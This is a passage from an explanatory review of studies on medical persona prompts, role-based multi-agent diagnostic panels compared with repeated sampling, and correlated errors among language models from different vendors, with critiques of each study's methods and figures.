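A model might process a case differently under two personas even when its answers are similar, as two clinicians may reach the same diagnosis by different reasoning. Liang and colleagues looked for such differences inside three versions of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every fragment of the text has a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and each position in the list is a unit. (Liang and colleagues call these units neurons.) They first ran the model on a question with a role prompt and again with a neutral one. For each layer *l*, they averaged the hidden states over all fragments and took the absolute difference:

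Δ*_l* = |mean(*h_l* with role) − mean(*h_l* without role)|.

The average of Δ*_l* over all units measures the layer's sensitivity to the role. The researchers kept the four layers with the highest averages and, within each, the 5% of units that had changed most. To test whether the model's answers depend on these units, they ran the model again with the units set to zero, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much accuracy fell.

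If the resident persona used its own pathway, masking the resident's units should hurt performance more when the model answers as a resident than when it answers as a medical student. If performance drops equally in both roles, the test gives no evidence of a separate pathway. Liang and colleagues also masked randomly chosen units in the same layers to check whether any drop came from the particular units rather than the number masked.

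On MedQA, masking reduced the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it played a resident, 6.0 when it played a medical student and 4.6 when it played a China doctor. These reductions differed by at most 1.4 points, and the differences were not significant. Swapping the masks also made little difference. For the medical student and the resident, *p* was 0.317 in the 14-billion-weight model and 0.362 in the 32-billion-weight model.

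The size of the effect is uncertain, however. In a separate test of masking strength, the paper reports a 0.46 drop in MedQA accuracy for the same setting of four layers and 5% of units. That is about nine times the drops just described, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparison between roles may still hold, but the absolute figures need checking.

The method could also miss a difference that exists. Prompts for a resident and a medical student share most of their meaning, so largely the same units may respond to both. Masking either set would then remove nearly the same part of the network and cause similar damage, even if the rest of the processing differed. The units that change most when a title appears may handle tone or vocabulary, while any medical difference could be in units that change less.

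Liang and colleagues also compared whole patterns of activity using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of hidden states arrange the same questions. A value of 1 means that questions close together under one role are equally close under the other, up to a change of scale. Across seniority levels in the 14-billion-weight model, CKA was between 0.96 and 1.00. The roles did not form distinct groups when the final hidden states were clustered. On a scale from −1 to 1, the clustering scores were 0.12 to 0.14 for the roles and 0.11 for the neutral and irrelevant prompts.

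In one of the models, hidden states with and without a role differed mainly in layers 1 to 25 and converged after layer 35. Liang and colleagues conclude that roles affect early language processing but not the core reasoning.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. Two runs on the same exam question share nearly all their text, so their hidden states should be similar under almost any pair of roles. Yet a small difference can still change the answer. If a model scores one option at 2.00 and another at 1.95, a shift of 0.06 between them reverses their order while barely affecting the overall pattern. Hidden states in the late layers should also converge when both runs end in the same letter.

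For a medical panel, the experiment's more serious limit is its choice of roles. The similarity analysis compared ranks such as resident, attending physician and chief physician, which in a real hospital differ in experience within the same field, whereas a cardiologist and a neurologist differ in what they know. The results make a specialist pathway inside the model less likely, but the experiment didn't look for one by comparing contrasting specialties.

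### Emergency personas in triage

Personas can substantially change a model's decisions when the task leaves room for judgment about risk. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The model had to recommend staying at home, routine care or emergency care. The cases were 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) and 201 people with complaints suited to routine care.

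Each persona was a single sentence, such as "You are a" followed by the role. The roles were emergency physician, emergency nurse, and bold and cautious versions of the physician. The controls were a "helpful assistant" and no persona. All five models had received medical training. Four were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, and the fifth was Google's MedGemma-27B. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so random sampling explains little of the difference between personas.

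On the emergency cases, the physician and nurse personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points. They also improved calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, by a similar amount. On the routine cases, they often lowered accuracy (by about 10 points in the detailed results) and worsened calibration.

Abdullahi and colleagues report that the two effects largely cancel across all cases, leaving a modest net gain. But simply pooling a gain of 20 points on 1,466 patients with a loss of 10 on 201 would give a net gain of about 16 points. The 20-point figure probably describes the stronger effects, or the combined figure gives the two groups more equal weight.

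The direction of the change is explained by the medical personas choosing emergency care more often than the controls did, by up to 21 percentage points in the smallest model. A model that sends more people to hospital will do better among patients who need to go and worse among those who don't. The job title may also have been a clue about the setting, since an emergency physician usually sees patients in an emergency department.

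Telling the physician persona to be bold or cautious had no consistent effect. In HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, the cautious version chose emergency care in 72% of cases and the bold version in 69%. In MedGemma-27B, the bold version chose it slightly more often, in 87% of cases compared with 85% for the cautious version. Developers therefore can't rely on writing "cautious" in a prompt to get a careful panel member.

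The study also compared the answer letter a model wrote with the letter to which it had assigned the highest probability. With a medical persona, the two matched about four percentage points more often on emergency cases in HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, but about 20 points less often on routine cases in some smaller models. In those smaller models, the persona seems to have made the written answer less consistent with the model's scoring of the options, which is a different effect from changing its assessment of the patient.

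The study also covered 466 questions designed to draw out unsafe advice. Three language models ranked the answers, and on average they rated those from medical personas as safer, more helpful and more accurate. They agreed little on individual cases, with a kappa between 0 and 0.1. In one exception to the average, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B's answers to questions about unlicensed medical practice ranked higher on safety and helpfulness without a persona than with the emergency physician persona.

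Three clinicians, all co-authors, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which persona had produced them. They preferred the medical persona in 77.5% of the safety judgments they made with at least 50% confidence. Abdullahi and colleagues take this as support for the model judges. But the pairs had been selected so that the judges preferred the medical persona in only half of them. If the clinicians' confident judgments covered both halves equally, they must have disagreed with the judges in more than a quarter of those judgments. The clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses on the quality of triage reasoning.

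### Why a change in caution is not a second opinion

A persona that moves a decision by 20 percentage points has changed more than style, but whether it can help a panel depends on which part of the decision process it changed. Suppose a model gives each patient an urgency score, and a persona changes only the threshold above which the model recommends emergency care. The table shows six patients and three personas with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

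| Urgency score | Correct care | Cautious (0.2) | Standard (0.5) | Bold (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency |
| 0.7 | Routine | Emergency | Emergency | Routine |
| 0.6 | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency | Routine |
| 0.4 | Routine | Emergency | Routine | Routine |
| 0.3 | Emergency | Emergency | Routine | Routine |
| 0.1 | Routine | Routine | Routine | Routine |

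The panel looks ideal by several measures. Each persona is right about four of the six patients, and they miss different ones. The cautious and bold personas never err on the same patient. The average correlation between two members' errors is zero, and at least one member is right about every patient.

The majority vote is still right about only four patients. It always matches the standard persona's answer, because the three members apply thresholds to the same score, and a majority recommends emergency care exactly when that score passes the middle threshold. This holds for any number of patients and any three thresholds. Three members with the same accuracy but fully independent errors would be right 74% of the time, compared with 67% here.

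The vote fails because all three personas rank the patients in the same order. The model scores a routine patient at 0.7 and two emergencies at 0.6 and 0.3, and changing the threshold can't correct that order. The panel needs a member that scores at least one of these patients differently, for example because it recognises a sign of stroke that the others miss.

A shifted threshold can still be useful. A lower threshold may suit a stroke unit, for example, because missing an emergency does more harm than an unnecessary admission. But a developer can get the same benefit without a panel, by using a single model with a suitable threshold.

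Real personas may do more than move a threshold. A model's weights hold far more medical knowledge than any one answer uses, and a surgeon persona could lead the model to consider a complication it would leave out with a plain prompt. That would change how it ranks patients by urgency. Abdullahi and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to each level of care, which could be used to check this. If patients ranked by their probability of emergency care stayed in nearly the same order with and without the persona, the persona would have mainly changed the model's caution. They report accuracy, calibration and the rate of emergency recommendations, but not how patients were ranked.

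## Role-based panels compared with a single answer from the same model

A persona that does little to improve a single answer could still help when agents criticise one another's work. Developers of role-based panels have reported large gains over single answers from the same model.

### Early results on exam questions

Tang and colleagues found that the MedAgents panel, running on GPT-4, answered 83.7% of their MedQA questions correctly. GPT-4 alone scored 73.0% when it answered directly and 74.5% with repeated sampling over five runs. Across nine sets of medical questions, the panel averaged 86.7%, compared with 80.6% for direct answers and 83.0% for repeated sampling.

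The panel's lead depends on how the researchers prompted the single model. In the runs behind the 74.5%, GPT-4 reasoned step by step without having seen an example. One such run scored only 61.8%, well below a direct answer, so the vote combined unusually weak answers. When the prompt included a few worked examples, repeated sampling reached 82.9% and the panel's lead shrank from 9.2 percentage points to 0.8. Tang and colleagues count this as a success because their panel saw no examples. But adding the examples raised the single model's score by 8.4 points, nearly as much as using the panel did.

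Kim and colleagues reported that MDAgents, which gives easy cases to one agent and harder ones to teams, had the best accuracy on seven of ten medical benchmarks. On MedQA it scored 88.7% with GPT-4, against 83.9% for repeated sampling with worked examples. Each benchmark had only 50 test questions, so the lead is two or three questions. In the same comparison, MedAgents scored 79.1%, below repeated sampling.

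Much of the MDAgents gain seems to come from matching the procedure to the case. On text-only questions, accuracy was 64.2% when a single clinician agent handled every case, 71.6% when a team did, and 65.8% when a sequence of teams did. It rose to 81.2% when the procedure was chosen for each case. The sequence of teams was only slightly more accurate than the single clinician, which suggests that extra specialists were not the main source of the gain. In another test, adding a moderator's review and retrieved medical texts together raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 80.3% without any change to the roles.

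The original MAC results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. MAC's discussion takes many more model calls than a single answer, and Bokov and colleagues point out that neither MAC nor MDAgents fully separates the effect of discussion from that of extra computing.

The most favourable evidence for roles comes from MAM, which Zhou and colleagues tested by adding one component at a time to a small text model with 8 billion parameters. On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, adding roles raised accuracy from 48.5% to 69.5%. Adding discussion then raised it to 77.0%, and adding web search raised it to 84.0%. On MedQA, roles raised accuracy only from 30.8% to 31.0%, discussion to 32.5%, and web search to 40.0%.

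A separate experiment in the same paper conflicts with these figures. With only a physician role added to the prompt, the same model scored 87.0% on PubMedQA and 50.6% on MedQA, higher than the complete panel on both. If those scores are right, the rest of the panel made the model worse. If the step-by-step scores are right, roles add 0.2 points on MedQA. The paper's main experiments also lack a repeated-sampling control.

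### Second opinions on published hospital cases

Exam scores leave out much of what a doctor wants from a second opinion, such as a specific and safe treatment plan. Bokov and colleagues therefore built AI Consilium from 300 case records in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series weighted towards unusual and difficult patients. Six physicians rated reports on 110 of the cases, and the researchers used these ratings to tune the instructions for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the judge.

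They tested eight models on the other 190 cases. For each case, a single model chose up to five clinical roles, wrote a separate opinion in each, merged and revised these opinions much as MedAgents does, with up to five rounds of review, and wrote a final version. Each model handled each case once in free form and once in a structured format with set fields and more detailed instructions, which produced 190 × 8 × 2 = 3,040 final reports. The judge scored each report from 0 to 3 on eight criteria.

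For the structured format, the judge also scored the opinion of the primary role, the specialty the model had marked as most important for the case. Five criteria applied to both this opinion and the final report.

| Criterion | Primary role's opinion | Final report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritising the clinical problems | 2.31 | 2.83 | +0.52 |
| Factual grounding | 2.02 | 2.39 | +0.38 |
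| Coherence of reasoning | 2.46 | 2.82 | +0.36 |
| Clinical conclusion | 1.27 | 1.38 | +0.11 |
| Safety | 2.02 | 2.13 | +0.10 |

The average over the five criteria rose from 2.02 to 2.31. Differences between models were larger than this gain. Structured final reports averaged 2.20 over all eight criteria for the weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and 2.77 for the strongest, GPT-5.6-Sol. Changing the format changed any one model's average by at most 0.06. On the five shared criteria, GPT-5.6-Sol's opinion from a single role averaged 2.49, higher than the 2.31 average for final reports across all models, so choosing a stronger model improved scores more than giving an average model a panel.

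The improvement was small on the clinical conclusion, the only criterion that takes the correct diagnosis into account. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on it fell from 1.88 to 1.69 after the synthesis. Neither change is reliable, because on validation cases the judge's scores for this criterion differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points. A judge that gave every report 1.5 could never be off by more than 1.5. (The published average includes a penalty, so it may overstate the error.)

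Bokov and colleagues argue that the synthesis had value beyond generating more text. They also acknowledge that the panel used more calls, context and tokens (the text fragments a model reads and writes) than a standalone opinion, and that no control used the same amounts. Their comparison supports the claim that the whole procedure improved the reports, but it cannot show whether the roles contributed to the improvement.

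### What a panel adds besides roles

A panel like MedAgents differs from a direct answer in several ways at once. The panel writes an analysis before choosing an option. It produces several analyses instead of one, so an accidental slip in one matters less. The agents then criticise a draft, the model revises it, and a final run of the model chooses an answer based on the result. All of this would still happen if every agent had the same instruction to answer as a doctor.

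*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for some of these parts. Its single-model methods and panels both ran on DeepSeek-V3, with 200 questions from each dataset.

| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Repeated sampling of direct answers | 77.7% | 81.2% |
| One answer with written reasoning | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Repeated sampling with written reasoning | 89.9% | 83.4% |
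| MedAgents | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| MDAgents | 78.8% | 77.2% |

MedAgents scored nearly eight points higher on MedQA than a direct answer. But written reasoning alone gained almost ten points, and repeated sampling added another 2.6. The panel scored 4.7 points below repeated sampling, even though it also uses written reasoning and several analyses. Each MedQA score has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so it is uncertain which of these two methods is better, though a large advantage for the panel is unlikely. On PubMedQA, the two were practically equal.

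Panels did better on some other tasks. On multiple-choice questions about radiology images, MedAgents scored 77.1%, compared with 69.6% for repeated sampling with written reasoning. This result favours the panel, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the roles, and specialised image models scored up to 89.1%. Teams of agents also completed more analyses of hospital data than the single model. On one set of 12 modelling tasks, the best team produced five correct solutions and the single model produced one. However, the teams could run their code to see whether it worked, while the single model could only write it.

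### Repeated sampling, self-revision and changed roles

Three controls would separate the effect of the roles from other influences. The first is repeated sampling with enough runs to match the panel's computation. Under its published procedure, MedAgents needs at least 16 model calls per question, even if every agent approves the first report: two to choose the medical fields, seven for analyses, one for the report, five for votes and one for the final answer. Tang and colleagues compared MedAgents with five runs of repeated sampling. In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues counted an average of 20.3 calls for MedAgents, 9.3 for MDAgents and 6.0 for repeated sampling. Tokens measure computation better than calls do, because an agent late in a discussion has to read everything before it. In AI Consilium, a complete panel used about 107,000 tokens per case in free form and 133,000 in the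 structured format.

In the second control, self-revision, the single model criticises and rewrites its own answer as many times as the panel revises its report. This shows whether revision improves the answer without a second specialist.

The third changes only the panel's role names. Giving every agent the neutral role of doctor tests whether specialties matter, while shuffling the roles, such as putting a dermatologist on a heart case, tests whether the specialties need to suit the patient. The table lists the controls in the main experiments of the six studies.

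| Study | Repeated sampling | Self-revision | Changed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Yes, with fewer calls than the panel | No | Yes, identical specialties |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, with fewer calls than the panel | Yes | No |
| Smit and colleagues | Yes, with accuracy plotted against cost | Yes | No medical specialties |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | No | Roles added to a direct answer |
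| Bokov and colleagues | No | No | No |

The self-revision entries refer to ensemble refinement, in which a model reads several of its own earlier answers and writes a new one. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared it with several forms of debate on GPT-3.5. With the best settings for each method, ensemble refinement and the strongest debate both scored 64% on MedQA, while repeated sampling scored 60%. The debate's advantage over repeated sampling depended on tuning. When Smit and colleagues chose each method's settings on other medical datasets, repeated sampling was one of the two best methods. None of these debates used medical specialist roles, so they test the value of discussion alone.

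Tang and colleagues came closest to running the third control. They compared a panel of six different specialties with panels in which every agent had the same specialty, all using GPT-3.5.

| Panel | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Six different specialties | 64.1% | 59.3% |
| Six agents with the same specialty | 59.2% | 58.1% |
| Four agents with the same specialty | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Repeated sampling, five runs | 61.3% | 52.5% |

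Giving the agents different specialties instead of the same one raised accuracy by 4.9 points on MedQA, or about 15 of the 300 questions, and by 1.2 points on MedMCQA. On MedMCQA, the panel with different specialties beat repeated sampling by 6.8 points, and six identical specialists beat repeated sampling by 5.6. On MedQA, the panel had no lead over repeated sampling when its agents all had the same specialty. The number of agents also mattered, since adding two more of the same specialty raised MedQA accuracy by 3.3 points.

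Even the MedQA result may overstate what roles contribute, because the experiment compares a panel of varied specialties with six agents of one specialty. Those six may do worse than six doctor agents with no specialty, since repeating a narrow persona can keep the whole panel focused on the wrong organ. Comparing the varied panel with agents that have no specialty would be more useful.

Tang and colleagues also removed individual roles. Removing the most relevant one lowered MedQA accuracy from 63.8% to 60.5%, and removing the least relevant one raised it to 66.2%. This fits the idea that suitable roles help and unsuitable ones distract, but the test used only 20 questions, so each question accounts for five percentage points.

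Their analysis of 40 wrong answers suggests a limit on what any role can do. They attributed 77% of the errors to medical knowledge that the model lacked or failed to use correctly. A specialist prompt might help the model recall a fact it has learned, but it cannot supply one the model never learned.

Later work that accounts for computation further weakens the case for roles. Bokov and colleagues report that clinical agent systems in a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues were only moderately more accurate than standalone models, but used more than ten times the tokens and took over twice as long to respond. With that many tokens, a standalone model could answer each question about ten times. Bokov and colleagues also cite non-medical work by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), which matched the amount of computation and suggests that debate has a much smaller advantage over repeated sampling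 than over a single answer.

The best available estimate is therefore that roles added between one and five points for GPT-3.5 on exam questions. On text questions with DeepSeek-V3, the role-based panels showed no clear gain over repeated sampling that could be credited to the roles. The roles might still have helped if another part of the panel, such as merging the opinions, reduced accuracy. Rerunning a current panel with neutral roles would show whether they did.

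### Roles as a checklist

The best reply to this evidence is that exam accuracy is the wrong measure. A panel may improve a patient's care even when its specialists agree on the diagnosis. A pharmacist agent might notice that a new antibiotic interacts with the patient's blood thinner, and a kidney specialist might lower a dose, but a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis wouldn't measure either contribution.

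This argument doesn't depend on the agents' errors being independent. A correct answer from only one agent usually loses a vote, but a warning from only one agent can still appear in a written report if the model that merges the opinions keeps it. Personas reliably add material from their specialties, as the surgical and oncology personas in the Tübingen cases did, even when they recommend the same treatment.

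Suppose a model with a plain prompt mentions a certain drug interaction in 30% of runs. Five plain runs would have a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of mentioning it at least once. A pharmacist persona that mentioned it 90% of the time would do better in a single run, but a plain prompt with the extra line "check for drug interactions" might too, without any panel. Roles used this way serve as a checklist, so a fair test would compare them with one agent given a checklist.

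In AI Consilium's structured format, the other specialties and the review rounds barely changed the score for management, meaning the plan for tests and treatment. The score was 2.71 for the primary role's reasoning and 2.74 for the final report. Free-form final reports scored only 2.44. The set fields and detailed instructions were therefore associated with a difference of 0.30, about ten times the 0.03 between the primary role and the final report. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the management score could not rise because the primary role's reasoning already had the maximum score in every case.

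Safety improved somewhat more, from 1.90 for the primary role's reasoning and 2.02 for its opinion to 2.13 for the final report. The final report's template had a field for safety warnings, which the roles' template lacked. But free-form final reports scored higher still, at 2.24, so that field may not explain the gain, and more detailed instructions evidently do not improve every part of a report.

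These scores are too general to show whether the panels caught more drug interactions. A better test would use cases in which physicians have listed the interactions, contraindications and necessary follow-up in advance. Researchers could then count the items a panel finds and the false warnings it adds, and compare these counts with those of a single agent that has the same list of concerns in its prompt and the same token limit.

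## How often models from different vendors make the same mistake

Models from different vendors do not share weights, but their developers train them on much of the same public text, so they can still make the same mistakes.

### Exam answers from hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. The first, run by the company Hugging Face, supplied answers from 349 open models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second, Stanford's HELM, supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. Both use versions of MMLU, a general knowledge test that covers subjects such as history, law and computer science.

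When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM. Choosing at random among the wrong options would produce matches 13% and 33% of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how this rate depends on what two models have in common. The table shows the rates their coefficients predict. "High accuracy" means both models are one standard deviation above their leaderboard's average.

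| Pair of models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
| Same company and architecture, average accuracy | no data | 54% |
| Different companies, high accuracy | 74% | 45% |

On HELM, when two models are both wrong, coming from the same company raises the chance that they give the same wrong answer by only two percentage points, while high accuracy raises it by 14. Two strong models from different companies will make fewer mistakes than two average models from one company, but when both are wrong, their answers are more likely to match.

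Among the open models on Hugging Face, company and architecture (the network's basic design) matter more than accuracy in how often two models make the same mistake. Models of similar size also agree more often. Two companies can each tune the same open model on medical text and sell the results under different names, so a buyer who chooses different vendors may still get models with the same architecture and starting weights.

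Some pairs of models on HELM made nearly identical errors. A Llama model that reads images and a related text-only Llama model chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.9% of their shared misses, which made up about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between those two models.

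These rates leave out the questions that only one model gets wrong, where a second model can help. Kim and colleagues also counted how often two models gave the same answer to questions that at least one of them missed. On HELM, the predicted rate for two models from different companies is 24% if both have average accuracy and 32% if both have high accuracy. In the remaining cases the two answers differ, which at least alerts the panel to a problem.

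A third dataset tested judgment instead of factual knowledge. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs. Deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies, and coming from the same company did not clearly change this. Part of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

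Shared errors also make a model less reliable at checking the work of another vendor's model. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' exam answers, and each marker accepted any wrong answer that it had also given. Each marker therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

### Why strong models agree more when they are wrong

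Strong models may be converging on the same misconceptions, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but their wrong answers may also match more often because of the kinds of questions they still miss. A weak model misses many ordinary questions, often because it is close to guessing, while the few questions a strong model misses are more likely to have one very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

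Faulty answer keys alone could greatly inflate how often two models seem to make the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a four-option test, and both models answer all of these correctly. On the other questions, the models err independently and choose at random among the wrong options. If each model errs on 40% of those other questions, the two will give the same answer on 44% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each errs on only 10%, they will give the same answer on 84%, even though they share no misconceptions.

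Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike and ignores differences in question difficulty. The link between accuracy and agreement is therefore well established for their models, but its cause is not. Models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, which would also mislead a real panel, or because the answer key is wrong, which only makes the panel look worse than it is.

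Turkmen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared tasks. On film reviews, which their models classified as positive or negative with 91–96% accuracy, the average correlation of the hidden scores was 0.90. On medical questions, where accuracy ranged from 66% to 83%, it was 0.55. The tasks differ in too many ways to show that accuracy caused the difference, but the few errors on film reviews may come mostly from ambiguous or mislabelled reviews that several models get wrong.

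### Newer models and tempting wrong options

Tieman and Markou's score for shared wrong answers adjusts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. It stayed above chance even among pairs of models whose texts differed most, although hard questions could explain part of the excess. Their models included versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok.

Differences between individual models accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation in how pairs' scores ranked, so a model that shared many errors with one partner tended to share many with others too. Tieman and Markou held accuracy constant in their main analysis and did not test whether stronger models share more errors.

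*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question several times, and the comparison used its most common answer.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both missed | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
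|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance level accounts for each model's tendency to choose some answer letters more than others. GPT-4.1, for example, chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. The chance level does not account for wrong options that any model would be likely to choose. The excess over chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus (*p* = 0.07).

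The models also tended to miss the same questions. Sonnet missed 18 of the 48 questions in its full set, and GPT-4.1 missed at least 14 of those 18, though it missed only about half of all questions. The samples are too small to test whether agreement is linked to accuracy. Sonnet was right on 63% of its questions and Opus on 58%, and a change of two or three shared errors would reverse which of them had the higher agreement rate.

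### Medical exam questions

The best medical evidence comes from Turkmen and colleagues, who tested 12 models on MedMCQA. Five were from OpenAI, two from Mistral, and one each from Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, Anthropic and Google. The researchers turned each of 4,183 questions into two yes/no items, one proposing the correct option and the other a randomly chosen wrong one. Because each item has only two possible answers, any two models that get it wrong have given the same wrong answer.

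The hidden-score correlations were about 0.4–0.5 between models from different families and 0.7–0.8 between models from the same family. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, these values correspond to ordinary error correlations of about 0.23–0.29 and 0.46–0.56. In the middle of these ranges, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 41% of the time if it comes from another family and 60% if it comes from the same family. Independent errors would give 20%, so choosing the second model from another family removes about half of the excess over that rate.

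One question was whether axonal transport, the movement of material along a nerve fibre, runs both towards and away from the cell body. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered yes, while most of the other OpenAI models in the example answered no. Turkmen and colleagues chose this question because it illustrates their argument, so it does not show how often models from other vendors answer correctly when most OpenAI models are wrong.

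The number of models that got each item wrong is more informative. The most common outcome was that all 12 were right. If 12 models with 75% accuracy erred independently, all 12 would be right on only 3% of items, and the most common outcome would be three wrong answers. So the models tended to be right on the same items, as expected if some items are easy for every model. Nine or more models rarely got the same item wrong, so at least four were usually right. But on a yes/no item, a model that guesses is right half the time.

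Yes/no questions may also exaggerate or hide shared medical errors. If several models tend to agree with whatever answer is proposed in a question, they will all accept the same false answers even if they share no medical misconception. Yes/no answers also can't show whether two models would have chosen the same wrong drug from a list of four.

On general knowledge questions from MMLU in the same format, the correlations were higher, at 0.6–0.7 between families and about 0.8 among the OpenAI models. Combining models from different vendors may therefore add more diversity on medical questions than the MMLU results suggest, although the two experiments used slightly different sets of models.

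### Children with rare bone diseases

Two models can also fail on the same real patients. *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients* (Ilić, Marić and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and DeepSeek on 45 children with inherited disorders of bone growth. Genetic tests had confirmed every diagnosis. Each model proposed three diagnoses per child from a written case summary that left out the genetic result. A paediatric endocrinologist and an orthopaedic surgeon read the same summaries and agreed on an answer.

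ChatGPT included the right disease for 28 children, DeepSeek for 29 and the experts for 37. Ilić and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 between the models, calculated on whether each was right, but their results by rarity show that it was at most 0.86. A kappa of 0.95 would mean that the models differed on only one child. They differed on at least three, because ChatGPT was right about one more child than DeepSeek in the group with less rare diseases, and DeepSeek was right about two more in the ultra-rare group.

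If the models' results differed for three children, both models would have missed the same 15. Independent errors would produce about six joint misses, or about eight after allowing for the two levels of rarity. The exact overlap is uncertain, but Ilić and colleagues say the models rarely disagreed. They do not report how often both models proposed the same wrong disease.

The human experts missed eight children, and DeepSeek missed seven of the same eight, which suggests that some summaries were difficult or incomplete for any reader. But the experts correctly diagnosed nine of the 16 children that DeepSeek missed, while ChatGPT correctly diagnosed only one, if the two models differed on only three children. The experts were more accurate overall, so they would have corrected more of DeepSeek's errors than ChatGPT did even if they reasoned in the same way as the models.

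Ilić and colleagues say the DeepSeek version was trained on medical articles, case reports and clinical data. If so, that training did not make its errors clearly different from those of a general model. Both systems date from 2024, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

### A second vendor compared with a second run

A model from another vendor should add more diversity than another run of the same model, and a rough comparison using Ding's data supports this. On 48 GPQA questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's runs gave its most common answer, so two of its runs would agree at least 79% of the time (0.89²). GPT-4.1's most common answer matched the Claude models' on only 48–63% of the questions.

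Some of this extra disagreement is useful. GPT-4.1's accuracy of 48% implies that it missed about 24 of the 46 shared questions, of which Sonnet would have answered about ten correctly. Another run of GPT-4.1 would seldom correct these errors, because the model tends to repeat its wrong answers. In the main part of Ding's study, 53 participants in a graduate course each ran a set of questions 50 times per model or prompt. For 77% of the GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of the runs, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong.

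The participants wrote their own prompts, and many of GPT-4.1's errors persisted across the different wordings. On 28% of the GPQA questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, meaning that at least 80% of its runs agreed and no more than 30% were right. This is limited evidence about the effect of rewording, because a typical question had only two or three participants and none of the prompts was designed to create a medical specialist.

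These studies include no equally direct comparison with specialist personas. The three oncology personas in Tübingen had error correlations of 0.56–0.63, about twice the cross-family values on MedMCQA, but the cases, scoring and mix of difficulty all differed. Turkmen and colleagues' comparison within MedMCQA is fairer because every model answered the same items. However, it compares different models from one family, and two personas on a single model would probably have even more in common than two such models.

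### Where shared errors could come from

Ilić and colleagues favour common training text as the explanation. They point to the medical literature, clinical guidelines and online case reports that both models were probably trained on. If a disease has only a handful of published cases, every developer has nearly the same few examples. If most of the available text repeats an outdated recommendation, models from several companies may learn it independently. This explanation fits the poor results on ultra-rare diseases, but Ilić and colleagues did not examine the training data, and a difficult case summary would have the same effect.

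Models from different vendors may also share errors because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The new model can pick up the other's mistakes even if the two companies never share weights. Distillation could explain why a pair such as text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 is unexpectedly similar, but so could a common base model or an undisclosed licence. The models' answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

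Similar tuning may also lead models from different vendors to make the same mistakes. After initial training, most developers tune their models towards answers that people prefer, which can make a model favour one answer more strongly without making that answer more accurate. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, that tuning on human preferences reduced this variety further, and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve the problem. That work concerns variety within a single model. If several companies tune towards the same preferences, their models could also become more alike, but this remains a hypothesis.

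Some answers counted as shared errors may reflect faulty questions rather than model mistakes. Ding found that a minority of the GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. All four models in the comparison between vendors missed the same six questions, including one where the keyed answer is B and every model answered D. If all six had faulty keys and the models agreed on each, removing them would reduce identical wrong answers from 10 out of 15 to 4 out of 9 for Haiku, from 10 out of 14 to 4 out of 8 for Sonnet, and from 6 out of 12 to none out of 6 for Opus. That is the most extreme case, but it shows that a small study's conclusion can depend heavily on a few questions that nobody has rechecked.

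## Same-vendor and mixed-vendor teams compared on diagnosis

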